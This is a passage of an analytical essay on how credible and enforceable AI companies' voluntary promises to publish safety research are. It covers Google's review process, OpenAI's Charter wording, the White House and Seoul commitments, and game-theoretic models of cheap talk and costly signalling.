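# Voluntary commitments by AI companies to publish research: how credible they are and what could enforce them

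## Why AI companies promise to publish research, and what would make a promise binding

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do much of the research on the systems they sell, and they largely decide for themselves how much of it to publish. Several have made publication commitments, which are promises to make some class of research public, in founding statements, blog posts and agreements with governments. These commitments mainly concern safety research, which studies how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it, as distinct from work that makes the systems more capable.

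AI companies made these promises voluntarily. The promises matter most when a company could lose money or its lead over rivals by publishing. Whether the company keeps its promise then depends partly on its own reasons for doing so and partly on whether anyone outside the company can enforce it.

### What a lab can release

A research paper describes a method or finding so that other scientists can check it and build on it. Code lets them rerun the experiments. Model weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023), a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, calls them the core intellectual property behind AI systems. A system card, or model card, is published with a model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. A risk report is the company's own assessment of the dangers its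 models pose.

A company's openness about one of these is little evidence that it is open about the rest. When Ee and O'Brien wrote, Meta let people download some of its most advanced models, while most other large developers were more reluctant to do so. A company can also publish a long system card with every model but leave its safety team's papers unpublished.

That difference complicates judging how well companies keep their word, because the promises concern research and most of the measured compliance concerns reports on models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government secured from them in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point for each one that a company's own public documents showed it had met. Seven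 indicators concern public reporting on models' capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. One concerns whether the company advances AI safety research, which is not the same as publishing it. OpenAI came top with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Those scores don't show how much of its safety research either company published.

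### How a finding becomes public

Researchers at an AI lab can publish a finding only if the company agrees. The fullest description of the approval process dates from December 2020, when the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin pieced together Google's procedure from internal webpages, correspondence and interviews. Google declined to comment.

Google's standard review looked for problems such as disclosing trade secrets. In June 2020, according to employees, the company added a round for "sensitive topics", dozens of subjects including the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing these topics. Outsiders would not notice if a study were dropped at that stage.

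Reviewers also changed the content of papers. A senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems, the software that picks what YouTube shows its users, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and the researchers removed every reference to Google products. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. Another team had found that AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text picked up from the internet. After researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, the team removed a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law, and Google published the paper. The scientific finding remained, but readers had no way of knowing that the team had once seen a legal problem in it.

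The company decides whether to approve, delay or refuse publication. According to *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, many firms have a de facto policy that they can stop a paper when that suits their interests. Meta added another round of review for its Fundamental AI Research lab, which upset some of the lab's members, Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google DeepMind has tightened review of papers that competitors might find useful.

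Companies seldom announce that they have refused to publish research, so outsiders tend to find out when somebody leaves. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) said he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic because getting approval to publish had become considerably harder, which outsiders could not see because he had kept pushing papers through. Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, gave publishing constraints as one reason for quitting OpenAI in October 2024, although he thought some constraints reasonable and had helped to write the company's policies. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported a blunter charge from a researcher who left later; the company defended its economic research team's work as rigorous and useful to the public. These accounts establish that companies restrict publication, but people who resign over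 it are not a random sample of researchers, so their accounts don't show how much research is blocked.

Some labs also let outside evaluators examine their models, but this only partly avoids internal review. According to Reuters reporting summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2026 that these evaluators should be free to publish their main findings, yet until at least early October both sought strict control over what was published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details, does not want to approve whole reports, and lets evaluators say when it has made large cuts.

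Outsiders cannot tell what share of its research a company publishes, because they do not know how much research it carried out. In 2020, Jeff Dean, a senior Google executive, said publicly that the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. Nobody outside Google could say what fraction this was of the papers its researchers had drafted or wanted to write.

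### Why promise, and why hold back

A company with this much control over the outcome could say nothing about openness, but one reason to promise it is recruiting. Scientists want other people to read their work, and some choose employers on that basis. Carlini chose Anthropic after more than twenty hours of talks with its staff, partly because they seemed to share his view that safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances, so the assurances that persuaded him were closer to a private understanding than to a public pledge.

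Another motive is to earn public trust, as social media companies tried to do earlier. Currier (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, quotes a CNBC report that over a decade ago, to show that it took the risks seriously, Facebook hired social scientists to study its effects on users.

Companies also benefit from each other's publications. If one lab finds a way to catch a model misbehaving, every lab is safer for knowing it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to trade such details in private, so papers, system cards and risk reports are the main way they learn about each other's work. Researchers at the companies told Cotra that they read these documents for practical help with problems such as monitoring. Cotra judges that the documents are rarely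 detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

A promise may also delay or prevent legislation. The companies that signed the White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Ee and O'Brien could not tell in 2023 whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. Wildeford took a more favorable view in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* in February 2025, arguing that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators made them law, and that a company that knows the government is watching has its reputation at stake. Both views are consistent with a company preferring to write its own rules, at least for a while.

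But rivals read published papers too. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a design that lets language models process large amounts of data efficiently, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* covers this episode. Helping rivals is less of a concern with safety research than with capabilities research, but the line between them is not always clear, since a method for making a model follow instructions reliably also makes a better product.

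Publishing a weakness reveals it to attackers as well as customers, so some secrecy is hard to fault. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that tests of whether a model can help build weapons of mass destruction produce dangerous information. An outsider who sees only that a result is missing cannot tell whether the company withheld it to prevent misuse or to avoid embarrassment.

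Legal exposure is the newest deterrent. In August 2026, US states showed a judge and an advisory jury internal documents to support their claim that Meta had deceived users about the safety of its products (MLex, 2026). The same month, a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research private because outsiders would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. In *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, Olson (2026) expects records of internal warnings and tests to influence verdicts against AI companies in the same way.

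This is less clearly a reason to keep research secret. Meta's internal documents hurt it because they seemed to contradict its public statements. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared court documents with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok had filed in Europe and found a consistent gap between the companies' safety claims and their own data. Secrecy protected the companies only until a court could see the files. A company that fears lawsuits may be safer not doing the research at all, which is worse for everyone else than doing it and withholding the results.

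### Credible promises and enforceable ones

A promise is credible to the extent that outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it. It is enforceable if some person or body can compel the company to keep it, or penalise the company for breaking it. A promise can have either of these qualities without the other, though people tend to confuse them.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on managing severe risks from its models, is a fair example of a credible statement with no enforcement behind it. Critics called the first version weak, and it never used the word "commit", which is why Shah trusts it. In the interview, Shah said that a company that commits to something in a blog post will be able to get out of it later, and cited Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy began with strong language about commitments, most of which was gone in later versions. Shah described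 Google as "very paranoid" about anything it says it will do, and so finds its words easier to believe. Shah works at Google, so this judgment should be discounted somewhat. The reasoning still seems right, though it has the awkward implication that a company can make itself highly credible by promising very little.

Facebook's statements about privacy are an example of the reverse, because they were subject to legal enforcement but not credible. A jury found that the company had misled users about its practices in the Cambridge Analytica affair, and in October 2026 Meta faced a $25 billion penalty over it, as Olson reports. Anyone who had known what the jury later learned would have had no reason to rely on the statements. Meta expects to win its appeal, and legal experts think the penalty will probably shrink. Even if it stands in full, it will have come nearly ten years after many of the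 details became public.

### What enforcement needs

To be enforceable, a promise needs a definite duty, someone who can detect a breach, someone with standing (the legal right to bring the claim in court), and a remedy. The White House commitments are an example of promises that lack these elements.

The signatories promised "generally" to advance AI safety research, among other things. The text gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to devise their own criteria. They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it. A definite duty to publish would also need to specify which research it covers, when that research must be published, and who rules on exceptions.

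The White House also didn't set up any mechanism to monitor the companies. A zero in Wang and colleagues' scores can mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it. Promises to publish research are even harder to monitor, because a company breaks them by withholding papers, and outsiders can't easily complain about papers they don't know exist.

Even if someone learns that a company has withheld research it promised in a blog post to publish, a reader of that post has no contract with the company and usually no claim that a court would hear. The states that sued Meta could go to court because they alleged that it deceived consumers, which is much narrower than failing to be as open as promised.

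The commitments carried no penalties, and Wildeford notes that companies can withdraw from such promises at any time with minimal immediate repercussions. Wildeford thinks they could be enforced indirectly, because courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do, and a voluntary practice that becomes common can turn into a standard of care. That standard would help someone injured by an AI product, but neither it nor a fine would get a withheld paper published. Publication also has to be timely, since a safety finding released ten years late will describe models that nobody runs any more.

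Five mechanisms might supply some of what these promises lack. A company can adopt a corporate form that puts a public purpose in its founding legal document and requires directors to weigh that purpose against shareholders' returns. Its board members, who are entitled to see inside the company, can check whether it keeps its promises. Donors, investors and grant-makers can make publication a condition of funding. Laws against deception let public authorities act when a company misleads people about its openness. Outside trackers cannot compel a company to do anything, but they can keep a dated record of what it said it would publish and compare that with what it published.

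## What the promises say, clause by clause

Whether a company has kept a promise to publish depends heavily on how it worded the promise. Eight parts of the wording matter: whom it binds, the verb it uses, the research or reports it covers, the deadline, the exceptions, who decides whether an exception applies, how the company may amend the text, and what evidence would show compliance.

A company that says it "will publish" its safety research takes on a duty, but if it says only that it "expects to publish", it has made a forecast and can publish nothing without breaking its word. Any sensible promise needs an exception for findings that would help attackers, but if the managers who want to withhold a paper also decide whether it is dangerous, they can use the exception to withhold anything. And without a rule on amendment, a company can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did with its Responsible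 Scaling Policy.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI has described its position on publishing several times since its founding. In the 2015 launch statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced*, its founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". This covers all of the researchers' work, not only work on safety, but it is weak because it requires only encouragement. OpenAI could urge everyone to publish, see nobody do it, and still have kept its promise. Outsiders also can't observe whether OpenAI encourages its researchers.

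OpenAI used firmer language on an early version of its mission page, where it said it would "not keep information private for private benefit". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has an undated copy of the page on its website. The promise is close to a flat prohibition, and it addresses the hardest case, in which a company would gain by keeping quiet. But whether OpenAI has broken it depends on motive, and a company that withholds a paper for commercial reasons can often find a safety reason as well. OpenAI added that in the long term it expected to "create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". If OpenAI had written such a process into the promise, it could have settled who decides on exceptions.

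The OpenAI Charter followed in 2018. In it, OpenAI committed to providing "public goods" that would help society on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. "Today", OpenAI wrote, this included "publishing most of our AI research". It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" in future, while "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research".

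OpenAI committed here to providing public goods, a category it left open, and said that in 2018 this included publishing most of its AI research. It forecast that sharing safety research would become more important, but it didn't promise to share more of it, or to keep publishing it if other publishing declined. "Sharing" is also looser than "publishing", since a company can share a finding with rival labs or a government without making it public. "Most" is hard to check because only OpenAI knows the total.

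Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI committed itself to "driving the broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community. This is a stronger basis for a duty to publish, because other labs can hardly adopt methods they haven't read about. But OpenAI could pursue adoption through private briefings or its products, so the commitment supports an expectation of openness more than a duty to publish any particular paper.

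OpenAI's passage on publishing has no trigger or threshold, but another promise in the same document is more definite. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to publish research. The two closest passages describe work that OpenAI could do without releasing a paper. One is a statement that OpenAI needs to "continue to do great work on technical alignment", which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. The other is a promise to work with other companies, governments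 and society on new risks.

Altman did make a different promise about openness, to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The promise is firmly worded, but it covers changes to the principles, not research. Altman also didn't mention the Charter in the document or explain why he had left out the Charter's passage on publishing, which makes the document an awkward first test of the promise. OpenAI could reply that publishing was never an operating principle, only an example of a public good. That would be consistent with the Charter's 2018 wording, but OpenAI would be conceding how little it had promised.

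Altman did explain one change of mind. OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and he now called this "a misplaced worry". He credited the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its strategy of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each level of capability. This was a lesson about products, though the change of mind might also have been a reason to publish more, since OpenAI had expected in 2018 that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. People can learn a good deal by using a product, but using it doesn't show them what the company's safety researchers found out about it.

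It is also unclear whether the principles replaced the Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treats them as a rewrite that shifts the emphasis from long-term safety to the economic and political effects of AI. If so, the passage on publishing has lapsed. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months later, and in it OpenAI wrote that the Charter would guide the company throughout the development of AGI. Neither document has a rule for which one prevails, so OpenAI can cite whichever suits it.

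In practice, readers may get more from a blog that OpenAI's alignment researchers run. In *Hello World*, the researchers say they aim to share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published" because it is too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper. They call the blog an experiment, so OpenAI could close it without breaking a promise.

### What companies promised governments

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the seven companies that first made the White House commitments, in July 2023. According to the government's fact sheet, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies committed to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The limits on this commitment are in a longer White House text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*.

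In that text the companies commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports must cover safety evaluations, limitations, effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But only models more powerful than the company's own current best are within scope. A company would not have to report on a cheaper, weaker model, or on a powerful one that it used only internally. It may also leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities unless it judges them "responsible to publicly disclose".

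Companies committed to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety", including research on how AI systems reach decisions and how to protect them from misuse. A company could keep this promise without publishing any of that research. Companies also agreed to join a forum for sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, which need not involve the public. Other parts of the text require secrecy. Companies must treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property and restrict which employees can access them.

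In May 2024, 16 companies meeting in Seoul agreed to a further set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises them as three outcomes that companies should achieve. The UK government's press release on the agreement described one element as "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". An approach to safety is a policy, so a company can be open about it without releasing the research behind it. The companies also kept exceptions for disclosures that would increase risk, and for those that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Naming commercial secrecy is unusually frank, because companies seldom give it as a reason for withholding safety information.

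The Seoul promises have a deadline. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies that had not already published a safety framework were to do so before the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set out how a company would measure the risks of its most advanced models. Anyone could check a company's website on the day of the summit to see whether it had published one.

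| Part | OpenAI launch, 2015 | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | OpenAI, as employer | OpenAI | Each company that signed | 16 companies at first, more later | OpenAI |
| Verb | Encourage | Commit (to public goods); expect (on publishing) | Commit to publish | Agree to publish | Will be transparent |
| Object | Researchers' papers, posts and code | Public goods, including "most" AI research in 2018 | Reports on new models; a separate duty to do safety research | Safety frameworks | Changes to the principles |
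| Deadline | None | None | No date, but each report goes with a model release | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Exceptions | None | Safety and security | Dangerous-capability results not "responsible" to disclose | Added risk; sensitive commercial information | None |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Nobody named | The company, by implication | The company, by implication | Nobody named |
| Amendment | No rule | No rule | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | No rule | Promise to explain changes |
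| Evidence of compliance | None available to outsiders | Published share of all research, a total only OpenAI knows | A report for each model in scope | A framework online by the deadline | An explanation alongside each change |

Outsiders can check the promises of 2023 and 2024 more easily because they can count what those promises cover. When a company releases a model, anyone can look for the report on it, but there is no such public sign that a shelved study exists. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published in February 2025, gave the company's own account of how it was meeting its commitments. It pointed to the safety framework OpenAI had published in December 2023 and listed system cards for models including GPT-4o, o1 and Sora. Readers can compare that list with the models OpenAI had released. The update also mentioned new research on adversarial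 testing, but it did not give the number of studies OpenAI had completed or withheld, and the commitments did not require that number.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord therefore isn't confined to hypothetical future systems.

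The companies agreed to four layers of controls, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board is to "oversee and receive reports" from the internal teams and the auditors, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

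The accord contains no promise to publish anything, although the signatories declared that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology. The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to release them or even a summary. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, but did not commit to making the results public.

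The accord commits companies to publishing less than the 2023 commitments did, but it doesn't cancel those commitments. They are meant to last until regulations cover the same issues, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that signed both is therefore still committed to the public reports it promised in 2023. The private audits could complement those reports, since a company may show an auditor things it would never publish.

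Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing it. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could tackle bad actors but, Duball notes, left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims.

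A moral obligation can still influence a company if others will blame it for falling short. But people can only blame a company for failures they hear about, and under the accord, reports of failures go to the company's own directors. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Companies can also decide how much of the results to disclose.

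### Why the OpenAI Charter is not a legal charter

Calling the accord a constitution makes a voluntary statement sound like a legal document. The name of the OpenAI Charter causes a similar and more persistent confusion. To a corporate lawyer, a company's charter is its certificate of incorporation, a legally binding founding document that the company files with the state and can change only through a legal procedure. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles on a website. OpenAI can edit it like any other web page, and including a promise in it does not add that promise to the certificate of incorporation.

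OpenAI adds to the confusion by writing in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is normally a legal obligation to act in someone else's interests, such as the duty directors owe to their corporation. OpenAI can't create one towards all of humanity just by announcing it. A company can put a duty to publish in its certificate of incorporation, but that is a separate step with its own difficulties.

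### Redrafting the Charter's sentence on publishing

Better drafting could nonetheless make the Charter's promise much easier to check. A stricter version might read:

> (1) OpenAI will publish every completed study of how its AI systems fail or cause harm, or of how to prevent this, whatever the results. A study is complete once its authors have circulated written findings inside the company. (2) OpenAI will publish each study within 90 days of completion, in enough detail for other researchers to check it. (3) Only the board's Safety and Security Committee may delay a study or withhold part of it, and only because publication would materially help someone to cause serious harm. Damage to OpenAI's commercial position is not a ground. Each decision lapses after six months unless the committee renews it. (4) OpenAI will keep a public log with an entry for every completed study. If the committee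 has withheld anything, the entry will give the general subject, the reason and the date of the next review. (5) OpenAI will announce any change to this clause 180 days before it takes effect and will keep the old text online. Studies that began before the change will stay under the old text.

The periods of 90 and 180 days are matters of judgment. A working version would also have to protect personal data and outside partners' secrets. It would still be a statement on a website, but outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing if OpenAI broke it.

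Under the duty to publish, OpenAI could no longer choose which findings to release. It would have to publish embarrassing results as well as flattering ones, and some safety methods that also improve its products, even though competitors could then copy those methods. Managers would have a reason to classify safety work as product development, and researchers might avoid writing up results they would rather keep private. Tighter definitions would help prevent misclassification, but no wording of the duty can make researchers write up their results.

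The deadline would shorten any lead a finding gave OpenAI. It would also take up researchers' time, because writing a paper that outsiders can check is much more work than writing an internal memo that colleagues can follow. A one-year deadline would ease both problems, but many of the findings might be out of date by then.

The committee in the third paragraph already exists. OpenAI reported in its 2025 update that the committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, so ruling on papers would extend its work only modestly. Product managers and lawyers could no longer block a study themselves, and directors would have to find time for technical disputes and take responsibility for each refusal. The committee would not be fully independent, because its members are OpenAI's own directors.

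I expect the log to meet the most resistance, because it would let outsiders see what share of its research OpenAI publishes. Rivals could infer what OpenAI was working on, and attackers might learn which weaknesses OpenAI had found but not disclosed. Anyone suing the company would have an index of documents to request. OpenAI could reduce these risks by describing withheld studies in very general terms, but if the entries were too vague, the log would not be useful.

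Advance notice would make OpenAI somewhat less flexible, and Altman values flexibility highly enough to have made adaptability one of the five principles. If OpenAI decided that the clause was a mistake, it would still be bound by it for another six months, and for longer for studies already under way. But Altman has already promised to explain when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, and the notice requirement would mainly require the company to explain before the change instead of afterwards.

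## When a promise to publish is cheap talk

A company could adopt the stricter clause word for word without intending to follow it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning it. Some cheap talk is still worth listening to, and economists can say fairly exactly when.

### When costless words inform

The standard model of cheap talk is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

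Suppose a lab knows what share of its safety research it will publish next year, and outsiders think every figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Outsiders want an accurate estimate, but the lab wants them to guess 10 points too high. They can't trust an exact figure, because the lab would inflate it. But they can believe the lab if it says only whether its share is above or below 30%. Outsiders who hear "below" will guess 15%, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" will guess 65%. A lab at 30% wants them to believe 40%, which is halfway between the two guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Labs below 30% do better with the low message and labs above it do better with the high one, so none has a reason to lie. If labs wanted outsiders to overestimate by 25 points or more, outsiders couldn't learn anything even from this rough message.

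According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender and receiver with the same interests can communicate everything, but if their interests are directly opposed, the messages convey nothing. A company that wants recruits to think it is open, whether or not it is, is close to the second case. A secretive lab would make the same promise as an open one, so recruits learn nothing from it. But the same company might be believable when it warns a rival about a failure that both want to prevent.

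The model is also limited to facts the sender already knows, whereas a promise is about what a company will do later. A company can sincerely make a promise and later change its mind, so outsiders need some reason to think that doing so would harm the company.

### Costs paid in advance and costs paid on breach

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a state's leaders can make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by speaking so publicly that their own citizens will punish them for backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders don't always behave this way, and found it puzzling that the model's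 logic against bluffing sometimes fails in practice.

A lab that releases the code for a valuable method gives up something it can't take back. A lab that publicly promises to release its findings within 90 days is trying to bind itself. But the promise has force only if outsiders can tell when the lab breaks it, and they can't see a paper that the lab has shelved.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that Fearon's distinction combines two questions: when the sender incurs a cost, and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Separating them gives four kinds of cost. The examples in this table apply Quek's categories to publishing.

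| | The company pays whatever it does later | What it pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk cost: it releases valuable code along with the promise | Reducible cost: it deposits money with an outside body and gets some back with each paper |
| **It pays later** | Instalment cost: it funds a team for years to help outsiders check its work | Tied hands: it loses staff, customers or money if it breaks the promise |

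Quek then ran experiments on how believable people found each kind of signal. With sunk costs, instalments and tied hands, a small cost made a signal no more credible than no cost at all, and only a large one helped. Reducible costs helped even when they were small. Quek studies relations between states, so the results may not carry over to companies. If they do, the prospect of a few days of bad press would not make a company's promise more credible, but a modest refundable deposit might. A company can also stop paying instalments, and Quek notes that a sender may need to tie its hands to make them believable.

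*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied the four mechanisms to AI. One case study compares signals from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4, which researchers interested in the model's risks received well. The card was less successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and had spurred competitors to speed up or get round their own safety reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and colleagues classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and judged that the delay made its commitment to safety more credible. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner, who was an OpenAI director when the brief was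 published, later said the comparison had enraged Altman.

The case study is a useful warning against reading one document in isolation. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue by delaying Claude, since outsiders don't know how much an earlier release would have earned. Delaying a product is also different from publishing research, since a company could delay a release for safety's sake and still keep its findings private.

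### A model of the decision to publish

Suppose a company has promised to publish its safety research and has just finished a paper. It will publish if

B + pR ≥ C

where B is the benefit of publishing, C is the commercial cost, R is the penalty if people notice that the company has withheld the paper, and p is the chance that they notice. B includes easier recruitment and goodwill. C includes help to rivals and lost sales. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, and the unit could be a million dollars.

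Let B = 2, R = 10 and p = 0.3. The expected penalty for withholding is then 3, which together with the benefit of 2 gives the company an incentive of 5 to publish. It will publish a paper if doing so costs it 3, but not if it costs 8. If p rises to 0.7, the incentive rises to 9 and the company will publish the costlier paper too. The minimum p for that paper is (C − B)/R, or 0.6. Doubling the penalty to 20 while leaving p at 0.3 would only just be enough, and if p is zero, no penalty is large enough.

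Without a promise there would be nothing to breach, so R would be zero and the company would publish only papers that cost it 2 or less. The promise therefore affects only papers that cost between 2 and 5. If the company had finished ten papers that would cost it 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to publish, it would publish two without a promise, five with one, and nine with one if p were 0.7. An outsider who sees five papers may well conclude that the company is keeping its word, because the published papers don't show that five more exist. So a promise can be binding for some papers and still be cheap talk for the ones that would cost the company most to publish.

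C is also likely to change. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) warned in comments to a California working group that companies may have stronger incentives to go back on transparency commitments as their models become more capable. More capable models may earn more, which would make any delay caused by transparency more expensive. A company could sincerely promise to publish when the typical paper costs it 3, then break that promise a few years later when the typical paper costs it 8. Penalties could grow over the same period, but no one has arranged for them to.

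A penalty counts for less the later it arrives. If the company values each year at 90% of the one before, a penalty of 10 that arrives in ten years is worth about 3.5 today. This lowers the incentive to publish from 5 to about 3, so the promise barely holds even for the paper that the company would lose less by publishing.

The model treats a company as a single decision-maker, which may overstate how credible its promise is. A product manager who blocks a paper gets the credit for protecting the product, while the damage to the company's reputation is shared by everyone there and may fall on the manager's successor. R should therefore be the reputational loss that the person making the decision expects to bear, which may be much smaller than the company's.

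### Repeated dealings and conditional promises

Companies decide whether to publish again and again, and one that breaks its word may lose future trust as well as suffering the immediate penalty. Let T be what this trust is worth each year, after subtracting the cost of keeping the promise in an ordinary year, and let d be the value the company puts on next year relative to this one. Losing trust for good then costs dT/(1 − d), and the condition becomes

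B + p(R + dT/(1 − d)) ≥ C

With T = 1.5 and d = 0.9, the lost trust is worth 13.5. At the original p of 0.3, the reasons to publish come to about 9, so the company will release an unusually costly paper, with C = 8, that it would have withheld if the decision came up only once. With d = 0.5, the lost trust is worth only 1.5 and the reasons to publish come to about 5.5, so the company withholds the paper. A company that expects the winner in AI to be decided within two years has a low d. If papers costing 8 come along every year, T may well be negative, since a reputation for openness would cost more to maintain than it brings in, in which case repetition doesn't make the promise more credible.

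Competition between labs is the other complication. Wildeford describes voluntary safety commitments as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. Suppose that when either of two labs publishes, it loses 3 and its rival gains 5. Each lab ends up 2 ahead if both publish and gets nothing if neither does, but each is 3 better off withholding, whatever the other does.

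A promise by one lab doesn't solve this, because its rival can then publish nothing and get the 5. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. It describes an alternative that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010, in which each party commits to act in a way that depends on the others' commitments. If one lab promises to publish only if the other makes the same promise, the second lab gets 2 if it agrees and nothing if it refuses, so it should agree.

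Once both labs have promised to publish, each can still avoid a loss of 3 by quietly withholding a paper, so the agreement holds only if the expected penalty, pR, is at least 3. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* notes that conditional commitments may be impractical because they require the parties to reveal how they will respond to one another. Each lab would also have to know what research the other had finished. A conditional promise would be fragile too, because if one lab were caught withholding, the other would no longer be obliged to publish.

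Conditional promises still have the advantage of lowering C, because a lab loses less ground by publishing if its rivals publish comparable work. If that brought C for the expensive paper down from 8 to 5, the lab would publish it even without better detection. Several companies made the White House and Seoul promises together, but neither agreement makes one company's duty to publish depend on whether the others publish.

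### How much rivals' use of research deters publishing

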